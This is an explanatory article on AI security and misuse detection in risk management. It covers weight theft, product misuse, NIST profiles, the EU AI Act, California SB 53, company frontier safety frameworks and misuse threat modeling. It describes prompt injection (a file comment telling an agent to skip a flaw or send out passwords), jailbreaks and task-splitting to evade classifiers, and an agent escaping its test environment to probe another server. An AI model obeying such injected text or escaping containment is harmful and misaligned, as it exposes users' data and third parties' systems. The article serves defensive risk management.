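# Security of AI systems and detection of malicious use in AI risk management

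## What AI security and misuse detection mean in risk management

AI security means keeping attackers from stealing, corrupting or taking control of AI systems. Misuse detection means noticing when people use those systems to do harm, such as breaking into computers or committing fraud. Security engineers mostly try to keep outsiders out, whereas misuse specialists monitor customers who already have access, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. AI risk frameworks, the documents in which organisations set out how they identify, assess, reduce and monitor risks, commonly include both.

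### The parts of a hosted AI system

Most people use AI models as a service. A company, the provider, keeps the model on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. The core of the model is its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training and stored in files. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the provider's help or permission, so providers of hosted models don't give customers the files.

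Customers use the model through an interface, either a chat page or a channel through which their own software can send requests. Each customer has an account, which tells the provider who the customer is or claims to be, how much they use and how they pay. Many providers also connect the model to tools, so that it can search the web, open files or run code. A system that takes actions with tools over many steps is an agent. The provider also keeps logs, which are records of requests, answers and tool actions. Without logs, nobody can reconstruct what a customer did.

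"AI system" means the model and the parts around it, including the logs. So a thief who uses an employee's password to read the logs has attacked the AI system, even though the model is untouched.

Suppose a provider hosts a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A customer uploads a program's source code. The model reads it, runs parts of it in a test environment and reports that an over-long file name makes the program overwrite its own memory. On request, it also writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take over the machine running the program. The program's maintainers want the report so that they can fix the flaw, but a criminal also wants it, preferably before the maintainers see it.

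### The risk management cycle

Organisations managed technology risks long before they had AI models, and the AI frameworks borrow heavily from that practice. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an organisation can collect its technology risks in registers and report them to senior managers. The draft links this work to six functions from NIST's general cybersecurity framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A simpler four-step version is enough to follow most AI frameworks.

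The provider of the flaw-finding model first identifies risks by writing a threat model, which describes who might attack or misuse the system, what they want, what they can do and what route they would take. It then assesses how likely and how harmful each case is. A useful measure is uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with the AI system than without it. If free tools already find the same flaws, the uplift is small, even if the model looks impressive. Some frameworks also set a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stronger protection is required.

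The provider then reduces the risk. It can add safeguards, which make misuse harder, and tighten the security of its own computers. Someone with the authority to stop the release has to decide whether the risk that remains, called residual risk, is acceptable. After release, the provider monitors the model by reading logs, taking reports from outsiders, and repeating its tests when the model or the attackers change, which starts the process again.

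Risk management tends to stall at assessment. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 published lists of AI risks and complain that almost all of them only name the risks. Their own list puts "Security and Misuse" in a single category. To show the missing step, they grade one risk, the leaking of personal data, using published test results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The test places an email address in the material the model is working with and measures how often the model discloses it. The rate was 0% with no further prompting, 51% after the testers showed the model one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three examples.

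The paper's severity scale runs from 0 to 5, and those rates score 1, 4 and 5. The model's grade is the worst of the three, because an average would conceal how quickly its protection collapses. The average rate here would be 45%, which describes none of the three situations. GPT-4-0314 is long out of date, so its results are weak evidence about current models. But the results of any test of security or safeguards also depend on effort, so a low failure rate means little unless we know how hard the testers tried.

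### Three meanings of "AI and security"

The phrase covers attacks on AI systems, attacks using AI, and defence using AI. News reports and policy documents switch between these meanings, but a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another.

An attack on an AI system targets the system itself. An attacker might copy the flaw-finding model's weights, slip corrupted examples into its training data, or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the system will read. For example, a comment in a source file might contain an instruction to ignore a particular flaw or to send the customer's passwords to an outside address. NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of such attacks in November, with a focus on agents. It sorts them by criteria that include the stage of the system's life at which they occur and the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities.

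An attack with AI uses an AI system to harm a third party. For example, a criminal might get an exploit from a model and use it on a hospital's computers. The model may have worked exactly as its developers designed it to. Such an attack is one form of malicious use, or misuse, which covers any use of an AI system by someone who intends harm, including uses outside computing such as fraud and weapons.

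In the example, the maintainers practise defence with AI when they run the same model as the criminal on their own code and fix the flaws it finds. Misuse detection is hard in large part because both use the same ability and may send the model identical requests.

NIST built its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 around the same three areas and drew them as overlapping circles. A single event can fall into all three. For example, if an intruder plants an instruction in a file that a defender's agent later scans, and the agent then sends out passwords, the event is an attack on an AI system, an attack that uses AI and a failure of AI defence.

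American government documents vary in their terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, points out that the order gives SI the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term does not imply a system more able than people. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December.

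### Two routes to the same ability

A criminal who wants what the flaw-finding model can do has two ways to get it.

One way for a criminal to misuse an AI model is through the provider's product. The criminal opens an account, perhaps under a false name, and asks the model for help. The provider will have trained the model to refuse some requests. It may also check who its customers are and run classifiers, which are separate programs that score requests and answers for signs of misuse. The criminal can try a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what the safeguards should prevent, or split the job into pieces that look harmless individually. Either way, the attempt passes through the provider's computers and leaves a trace there.

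The other way is to steal the weights, for example by breaking into the provider's network or bribing an employee. The thief then runs the model on their own hardware, without most of the provider's safeguards, because those are not part of the weights.

| Safeguard | Against a customer of the product | Against someone who holds stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that training put into the model | Hold until someone finds a jailbreak, which the provider can then try to close | Come along with the weights, but the holder can train them away |
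| Classifiers on requests and answers | Block or flag suspicious exchanges | Absent |
| Account checks, limits and bans | Restrict who can ask and how much | Absent |
| Logs | Let the provider investigate | In the thief's hands, if they exist at all |
| Later improvements | Reach every customer | Never reach the copy |

Security and misuse detection should be paired because each loses much of its value without the other. A provider could spend years on its misuse classifiers and lose nearly all the benefit in one theft, because whoever has the weights can run the model without those classifiers. Theft is also hard to undo, since the provider can close an account but cannot recall a stolen file. Likewise, there is little point in guarding the weights closely if anyone with a payment card can use the model to write exploits.

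Theft of a model's weights and misuse of the product do not necessarily deserve equal effort. A thief needs the skill to break in, the hardware to run a large model and people who know how to operate it. Theft is therefore mainly a risk from governments and well-funded criminal groups, while almost anybody can use the product. Which route deserves more worry depends on the attackers in the threat model. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-level scale of protection for weights, with each level designed to resist a stronger class of attacker. The priority also depends on how much uplift the model gives attackers over what is already available. If a comparable model is free to download, few people will bother to steal this one, and its safeguards will prevent less harm.

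Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, does not fit neatly into either route. A group that distills a model without permission uses the product as a customer and never obtains the original weights, but it ends up with its own model that has some of the original's ability and may lack its refusals.

### When misuse counts as a security incident

If theft and misuse lead to the same harm, they may not be different kinds of event. Speakers at a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 distinguished between them in different ways. The workshop had more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

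In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident on NIST's behalf. In the first, the AI system is the object, and someone compromises its security, as in model theft or prompt injection. In the second, the system is the subject, and its use or malfunction causes harm without such a compromise. Their examples of misuse include a state that spreads a hacking operation over several accounts with one provider. They also count distillation as misuse when the aim is an uncensored copy, although a provider might well regard it as a kind of theft.

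Sean McGregor heads the Responsible AI Collaborative, which maintains a public database of AI incidents that held 6,173 reports at the time of the workshop. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) uses three categories (attacks on systems, misuse and accidents) but treats the first two as partly overlapping. One slide reads, "Misuse maps to security in the presence of guardrails", where guardrails are safeguards. If a provider has decided that its hosted model should not serve a certain request, and the model serves it anyway, somebody has got past a control, which is what security teams mean by an incident. When a customer jailbreaks the flaw-finding model and leaves with an exploit for a hospital's software, the hospital faces an attack with AI, and the provider has also had a security failure.

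US federal law offers some support for treating misuse of an AI system as a cybersecurity incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, quotes a statutory definition that includes violations of "acceptable use policies" as well as threats to data and systems. AI providers publish such policies for their customers. However, acceptable use policies traditionally govern how staff use an employer's computers, and it is a stretch to assume that the drafters had a chatbot's terms of service in mind.

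The classification affects how companies respond. McGregor observed that companies already collaborate on security problems to make their products safer, whereas records of accidents can be used as evidence against them in product liability cases. A company that treats a jailbreak as a security incident sends it to a team that knows how to keep evidence and warn other firms, while one that treats it as a customer's bad behaviour may only close the account.

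McGregor's test requires a host and a rule, and both can be missing. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A person who runs such an open-weight model at home and uses it to attack a hospital is misusing it, but no provider is serving the request and no provider's control has failed. The attack is a security incident for the hospital but not for the developer, which has no logs of it to read.

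A missing rule is more awkward because it arises inside a well-run service. Suppose the provider allows customers to look for flaws in widely used open-source programs, since defenders couldn't get any use from the model otherwise. A criminal asks for such flaws, gets an honest answer and writes the exploit by hand. The model has answered a request it was supposed to answer. The provider could forbid the purpose instead of the request, with a term against breaking into other people's computers, and the criminal would then have broken a rule. But nothing in the text of the request reveals the purpose, so a filter on single requests will miss it. The provider has to look for signs elsewhere, in the history of the account or in reports from victims.

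### Agents that act without instruction

Attacks and misuse both involve a person who means harm, but an AI agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. Suppose a customer tells the flaw-finding agent to test one program in a closed environment, and the agent finds a way out and starts to probe another company's server. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency call this a control incident, and they wrote their October 2026 practices for such cases. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One can lead to the other, as in this example.

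NIST, NSA and CISA treat an agent that obeys a prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the order. They treat a model with a deliberately planted hidden trigger the same way, so both cases count as attacks. The same burst of traffic from the same agent could therefore be misuse if a customer instructed it, an attack if someone planted the instruction in a file, or a control incident if the agent acted uninstructed.

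Control incidents are a separate subject because they involve no attacker or malicious customer, and their remedies lie mainly in how developers train and contain their agents. During an incident, however, responders may not know which kind of case they have. They will have to trace the logs back to the point where the agent changed its behavior and check whether anyone told it to.

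## Choosing a framework and reading what it requires

Which rules on AI security and misuse apply to an organisation depends on whether it builds models or only uses them, where it and its customers are, how large the model and the company are, and what it has already promised in contracts or in public. A company that trains a very large model may have to follow European law, the laws of two American states and its own published policy. If a hospital buys a chatbot, most of those rules bind the supplier rather than the hospital.

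The documents differ in how binding they are. A regulator can fine a company that breaks a law. International standards are voluntary, but auditors can certify organisations that adopt them, and some customers require the certificate. NIST's guidance is also voluntary unless a contract requires it. AI companies also write their own frameworks. They once risked only their reputation by breaking them, but California can now penalise a large developer that does so.

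It helps to read each document twice, once for security and once for misuse, because many cover one in detail and the other hardly at all. It also helps to check which attackers the organisation is expected to keep out. Defending against a foreign intelligence service takes different work and a much larger budget than defending against an amateur hacker. If a document requires "adequate" security without specifying an attacker, the organisation has to choose one itself.

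### NIST's general framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation assigns responsibility, works out where and how it uses AI, tests for the risks it has found, and acts on the results.

The AI RMF gives little space to security. It lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven traits of a trustworthy system, alongside others such as safety, privacy and fairness. For practical security work, it refers organisations to NIST's separate cybersecurity documents. An organisation could follow the AI RMF conscientiously and still not know how strongly to protect its model weights.

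NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a companion for generative AI, released in July 2024, and an April 2026 concept note that proposes another for operators of critical infrastructure. NIST also has a draft for developers, AI 800-1, on the misuse of powerful models.

The main framework, from NIST, is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Dropping misinformation could narrow the framework's guidance on misuse, since people use AI models in influence campaigns.

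### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's most detailed treatment of AI security is the Cyber AI Profile. It is a "community profile", which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to the shared concerns of a group of organisations. Earlier profiles covered manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. The Cyber AI Profile is for any organisation that builds or buys AI, uses it to defend itself, or might face attackers who use it.

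The Cybersecurity Framework divides its six functions into 106 subcategories, each describing a result that an organisation should achieve, such as "Vulnerabilities in assets are identified, validated, and recorded". *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds to each subcategory what changes when AI is involved. It does this in a table with a row for each subcategory and a column for each of the three areas introduced earlier. Secure covers the organisation's own AI systems, Defend covers its use of AI in cyber defence, and Thwart covers its resistance to attackers who use AI.

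Of the six functions, Govern covers policy and responsibility, Identify covers knowing what the organisation has and what threatens it, and Protect covers safeguards. Detect covers noticing an attack, Respond covers handling it, and Recover covers getting back to normal.

The vulnerability subcategory, ID.RA-01, shows how this works. A hospital might run a patient chatbot, use an AI tool to sort security alerts, and store X-ray images on an old server.

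Under Secure, Megas and colleagues point to new kinds of vulnerability, such as inputs crafted to mislead a model. The hospital should therefore record the risk that a hidden instruction in an uploaded referral letter might redirect the chatbot. Its existing list of software flaws may have no place for this risk, because there is no faulty line of code and no patch to install.

The advice under Defend is to include attacks on AI in the vulnerability process and to keep up with recent threat reports. For the hospital, that means checking whether an intruder could make the alert-sorting tool ignore the intrusion by writing text into a log file.

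The X-ray server contains no AI, but Thwart still applies to it. Attackers using AI may find and exploit ordinary software flaws sooner, so the hospital has to find and fix them faster than its old policy required. If that policy allows thirty days to fix a serious flaw, the hospital should check whether thirty days is still safe.

The draft gives ID.RA-01 the top priority in all three areas, but it does not specify a number of days or name a test that the chatbot must pass. A profile describes results, so organisations have to look elsewhere for the specific measures, known as controls. NIST is writing a companion series that adapts its existing catalogue of controls to particular uses of AI, including generative AI and agents.

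Thwart, in the Profile, is for organisations that AI-equipped attackers might target. It does not give model providers a programme for finding criminals among their own customers, and Megas and colleagues place everything beyond cybersecurity out of scope. A provider worried about customers who seek help with fraud or weapons therefore needs another document.

### How firm the Profile is

Megas and colleagues published the Profile on 16 December 2025 as a preliminary draft, which comes before the "initial public draft". NIST planned to release the initial public draft in 2026, but by mid-November 2026 it had not appeared on the project's page, where the status was still "Reviewing Comments". The page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, in line with the presidential order on "SI". Policies and contracts that cite the Profile should give the date of the draft.

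The priority numbers are the part of the draft least likely to survive into the final version. The draft marks each subcategory 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational) in each area, and describes the ranking as subjective. The numbers are also easy to misread, because a 1 can mean that an existing task has become more urgent without adding any new AI work. For instance, choosing and tracking responses to risk gets a 1 under Thwart, although the entry explains that the necessary controls are the same as before.

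NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) set out four options after more than 1,400 comments, and NIST preferred to drop the priorities. The essay argues that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, and that a ranking could soon be out of date or clash with the priorities in another profile the organisation already follows. A security manager who needs money for something NIST marked 3 may also find the number used against the request.

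These are good reasons, but without the numbers the list of 106 results has no order, which makes it hard to start on when one person does all the security work. Participants at a workshop in January 2026 told NIST that small and overstretched organisations needed practical help. Such organisations will have to rank the results themselves, based on the risks they face.

Some commenters also disagreed with NIST about how different AI security is. The draft uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where NIST found nothing special about AI. These commenters objected that language models bring problems that ordinary controls don't cover, including theft of weights and attacks through prompts. NIST replied that encryption, for example, works the same way on model weights as on any other stored data.

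Both sides have a point, since they are talking about different tasks. Encrypting a file works the same way whatever the file contains, but deciding what an agent may do after reading an untrusted email is new to most security teams. NIST's preferred new wording is that "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". It also considered a longer definition with a reminder to apply existing safeguards to AI components, the connections between them and the channels through which they act. That reminder would have been useful to anyone deploying agents, because with agents a mistake in those channels can do the most damage.

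### A standard that organisations can be audited against

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Like other management standards, it mainly sets out a process. The organisation decides which of its activities the standard will cover, assesses their risks and their effects on people, selects controls and checks whether they work. An annex lists possible controls, including some on logging, suppliers and responsible use. The organisation may leave out those it considers irrelevant if it explains why.

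A certificate therefore shows that an auditor found a working process, not that the chatbot resists prompt injection. A buyer learns more from the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the supplier adopted and those it left out. The buyer should also check that the certificate covers the product on offer, since a company can certify just one part of its business. Many organisations pair the standard with ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, which covers keeping intruders out in much more detail.

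### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act deals with security in two places because it regulates systems and models separately. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which include some medical devices and systems that triage emergency patients. Providers must make these systems resilient to attempts by outsiders to change how the systems behave. The article lists several kinds of attack, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not address legitimate users who use a properly working system to commit crimes.

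Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to attack it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but the article doesn't define "adequate".

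The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills some of that gap. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. A signatory must set a security goal that states which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the company expects given what its models can do. A company whose model would interest a foreign government therefore has to consider that government, but the company itself makes the first judgement about whether its model would attract such interest.

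The Code exempts a model from these security measures if a more capable model is already free to download, since a thief would gain little. It also requires safeguards against misuse that can withstand deliberate attempts to get round them, such as jailbreaks. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

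California's SB 53 relies on public disclosure. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish, and then follow, a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. The state sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework.

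SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gets an exploit from a model and attacks a hospital by hand, the attack would appear to fall outside the definition, however bad the result.

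New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach.

| Document | Whom it binds | Security duty | Misuse duty | Attacker assumed | Legal force and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Nobody; any organisation may use it | Make systems "secure and resilient" | None specific | None named | Voluntary; published January 2023, under revision |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Nobody; any organisation may use it | Protect AI systems, their data and their supply chain | Resist attackers who use AI; no duty to monitor customers | Attackers with AI, including unskilled ones | Voluntary; preliminary draft of December 2025 |
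| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Assess risks and choose controls | Set rules for responsible use | None named | Voluntary, with optional certification; published December 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Resist tampering, corrupted data and crafted inputs | None for users with legitimate access | Unauthorised outsiders | Law, but duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet |
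| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Adequate" protection of the model and its infrastructure | Assess and reduce systemic risks | None named | Law; has applied since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Companies that sign it | Set a security goal and meet it | Build safeguards that withstand attempts to get round them | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the company expects | Voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55; published July 2025 |
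| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow practices for protecting unreleased weights | Publish and follow a method for reducing catastrophic risk | People inside and outside the company | Law; took effect January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Law; signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 |

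### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

The leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. In most of these, the company lists dangerous abilities that a model might gain, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for each. It tests its models against the thresholds and describes the safeguards and security that it will have in place when a model crosses one. These frameworks usually concern catastrophes, while a company's usage policies and general security programme mostly cover ordinary fraud and leaks of customer data.

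Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to stop training or releasing more capable models if the matching protections weren't ready. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, the company separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to carry out the industry recommendations alone. Later versions keep this division.

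Anthropic's stated reason is that some protections only work if everyone adopts them. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic also argued that it could not reach the highest levels of security alone, because resisting the most capable states would probably take government help. It has replaced the old promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

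Critics reply that everyone knew in 2023 that rivals might not stop, and that the promise was valuable because it would bind the company when keeping it became difficult. A roadmap goal doesn't bind in this way, since the company can revise it when it is about to miss it. Critics also worry that other developers, having copied the policy's structure, may now weaken their own commitments too.

The critics are right that the policy gives less assurance than before that the company will stop. Still, it is hard to fault Anthropic for withdrawing a promise it no longer expected to keep, since outsiders might have relied on it. Anyone assessing Anthropic should count only its own plans as protection and treat the industry recommendations as an opinion about policy.

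OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its own method for sorting dangerous capabilities into tiers and deciding which safeguards they need. The company's separate Frontier Governance Framework deals with its legal duties. An assessor needs both documents and should check which one contains a given commitment, because a regulator may have no power to enforce a commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

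The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for misuse and for models that might undermine human control. It recommends a level of security for each. Before releasing a model that reaches such a level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A year before Anthropic moved towards the same position, Google DeepMind had warned that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers took similar ones.

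### How the company frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of these documents in December 2025. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

The scores ran from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best existing practice from any of the twelve on every criterion. Companies could therefore make up much of the shortfall by copying one another, but nearly half of what the researchers looked for did not exist at any of them. Hardly any company gave a numerical limit for acceptable risk, named a capability at which it would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for risks that nobody had thought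 of.

The study graded written frameworks, so a company with good security and a short framework would score badly. It may be too early to expect numerical risk limits. Aircraft makers can estimate failure rates from millions of flights, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted attacks. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because a company can name a capability that would trigger a pause without calculating a probability. The grades also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so they don't show whether that revision made the policy better or worse overall.

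### A hospital that buys a chatbot

Suppose an American hospital buys a chatbot that answers patients' questions and can look up their appointments. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to the hospital, because it hasn't trained a model. The most important law is HIPAA, an older law on health records that requires hospitals to assess and reduce risks to electronic patient data. If the supplier handles that data for the hospital, the two also need a contract that requires the supplier to protect it.

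The supplier may point to a framework published by the developer of the underlying model. That framework probably covers weapons and catastrophic cyberattacks. The hospital is more likely to have problems with a chatbot that shows one patient another's appointments, or that follows an instruction hidden in an uploaded letter. The hospital should ask for test results on those problems and for a clear statement of who keeps the logs and who may read them.

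The Cyber AI Profile is a better guide here, even though it is still a draft. Megas and colleagues recommend tracking the data an AI system uses and the conditions attached to it, and telling staff how the system fails and what to do when it does. They also warn that even a small change to a model can have effects that nobody can predict without testing. The hospital should therefore ask for notice before the supplier switches models, and should repeat its own tests afterwards. It also needs to update its staff training, whether or not it buys the chatbot, because attackers can now fake voices and write convincing messages.

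In the European Union, the answer depends on what the chatbot does. A system that gives out visiting hours is not high-risk. If the hospital starts using the same chatbot to decide which emergency patients go first, that changes the system's purpose, and the hospital can become the provider of a high-risk system under the Act. The hospital would have to comply with Article 15 once the high-risk duties apply. A manager could make this change without buying anything new, so somebody should have to approve new uses as well as new purchases.

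### A developer of a frontier model

Suppose the company behind the flaw-finding model from the previous section used more than 10^26 operations in training, earns over $500 million a year, and sells in Europe and the United States. Article 55 and SB 53 both apply to it, and the RAISE Act will apply later. If the company signs the Code of Practice, it also has to write down a security goal.

It makes sense to start with the goal, because the other security decisions depend on it. Both criminals and intelligence agencies would want this model. A goal that covered only criminals would be cheaper to meet but hard to justify, because finding unknown software flaws is a large part of what intelligence agencies do. The company can reuse this list of attackers in its Californian framework, which must explain how the company protects unreleased weights.

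Misuse takes more care because the legal definitions differ. The Code's cyber risk covers helping people carry out large and sophisticated attacks, and expressly includes automated discovery of flaws. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A team using only California's definition could therefore miss the most obvious misuse of its product, in which a person asks for an exploit and then uses it. It is safer to assess misuse once, using the broadest definition, and note which findings each law requires the company to report or publish.

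A company's lawyers may advise it to publish as little as possible, because under SB 53 the state can enforce a specific promise, such as fixing a certain kind of jailbreak within a week, while a vague promise is almost impossible to break. Customers and regulators should therefore judge the company's framework by how many of its commitments are specific enough that an outsider could tell if the company broke them.

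## Writing the threat model

Frameworks call for a company to assess misuse, but the company has to work out who would misuse its model, how, and how much more harm they could do with the model than without it. The threat model records those answers, which need to be specific enough for a test to contradict. "Criminals may use the model in cyberattacks" is too vague because it is true of almost any model, and it doesn't help the people who build safeguards decide what to build.

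A threat model is easiest to write by starting with the harm, such as a hospital being unable to open its patient records, and working backwards. The writer next decides who would cause that harm, including their skill, money, numbers and motive, and how they would get access to the AI model, which might be through an ordinary account or a stolen copy of the weights. The writer then lists every step the attacker has to complete and marks the ones where the model helps. People who start with the model's abilities tend to list impressive feats, many of which don't remove any obstacle a real attacker faces.

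### The procedure in NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the fullest official procedure for modeling misuse threats. It is the second draft of NIST guideline AI 800-1, and the institute, then part of NIST, wrote it mainly for companies that train large general-purpose models.

Threat modeling starts before training. A developer forecasts the new model's capabilities from similar models already in use, then writes a set of threat profiles. Each profile covers the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. It doesn't cover how the actor gets access to the model. Theft and malicious insiders come under a separate objective, so a developer can easily write careful profiles that all assume the actor is a paying customer.

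Because developers cannot profile every hacker, the institute suggests grouping actors by motive and sophistication, for example by separating criminals who rely on ready-made tools from state groups that build their own. A single AI capability may need several profiles, since a gang and a government would use a newly found software flaw for different purposes.

Cyber defenders call the chain of tasks in an attack a kill chain, and they have published detailed catalogues of what attackers do at each stage. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which recommends starting from those catalogues and from past disasters such as the 2017 NotPetya malware attack. It also recommends that developers look for bottlenecks, the steps that currently stop or slow a given attacker. For example, a gang that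 already knows how to encrypt a hospital's files gains much more from help finding an unpatched flaw than from help writing a ransom note.

How reliable the model has to be also varies by step. A 2% success rate could be plenty for finding flaws on the attacker's own machine, where they can fail a thousand times with little consequence. The same rate could be useless on a closely watched network, where one failed attempt may give them away.

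For common crimes, the institute suggests starting from the harm they already cause and asking how the model would change it. Its reasoning fits a simple formula:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

In the institute's terms, a model that coaches beginners raises the number of attackers (accessibility), one that takes over slow work raises the number of attempts (automation), and one that supplies better techniques raises the chance that an attempt succeeds (attainment).

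In the institute's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. A job that took 100 hours now takes 80, so the attacker can do 100/80 = 1.25 times as many, and the harm rises by 25%. If that kind of crime costs $400 million a year, the model adds $100 million in harm. The institute warns that the real effect could be smaller, because each extra victim may be harder to attack, or larger, because attacks that take less work attract more attackers. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in likelihood.

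These calculations are useful, though not as forecasts, because the team has to write down each guess separately, and a critic can then challenge the weakest one.

### A draft that never became final

Comments on the second draft of NIST's guidelines on misuse risk closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, has shown "processing consultation" since then, with no later step. Five days after the draft came out, President Trump revoked the executive order from which the draft took its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Companies can still use the method, but they should cite it as a draft of January 2025.

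The first draft, of July 2024, drew objections to its scope. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on that draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that at least 180 public models met the parts of the definition about size and training. Developers had no clear way to tell which of those were dangerous enough to count. The researchers also opposed basing release decisions on whether a risk estimate exceeded a fixed limit on probability and severity, and wanted NIST to allow capability thresholds too. The arithmetic above is loose, which supports their objection.

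In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context. It also asked for a way to report incidents and for attention to networks of agents, where misuse of one agent can spread to others.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the changes made after more than 70 experts commented. The second draft has new appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, which is where the formula's components come from. It also has more on open models, companies other than the developer, and marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists.

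The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, criticized the second draft and argued that developers should consult independent experts when writing the profiles, because employees have a strong interest in the outcome. It also wanted developers to consult social scientists, who know more than engineers about how criminals behave. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among five requested changes, so the dispute over thresholds was still open.

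### Capability thresholds are short threat models

Companies rarely publish full threat profiles, but they do publish capability thresholds, which are threat models condensed to a sentence or two. Amazon's cyber threshold, one of six that the Frontier Model Forum reprints, is fairly complete. The actor is a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The steps are finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation, and the baseline is publicly available research and tools. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "high impact cyber attacks" and severe harm but doesn't include an actor or any steps, so two careful testers could disagree about whether a model had reached it.

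OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three cyber tiers, which count more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as severe harm. Tier 2 covers help to "small organizations". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses almost the same wording for its High level but doesn't specify who receives the help. Specifying the actor helps testers because they can ask what a group of ten people would gain.

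Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its actors in more detail, but none of its four thresholds covers cyber risk. Anthropic keeps its cyber tiers in a separate compliance framework. The comparison below therefore looks at how each company describes an attacker, and doesn't show which company is stricter.

| Threshold | Actor | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber tier 1 | Not specified | Help no better than public sources, or material help with known methods |
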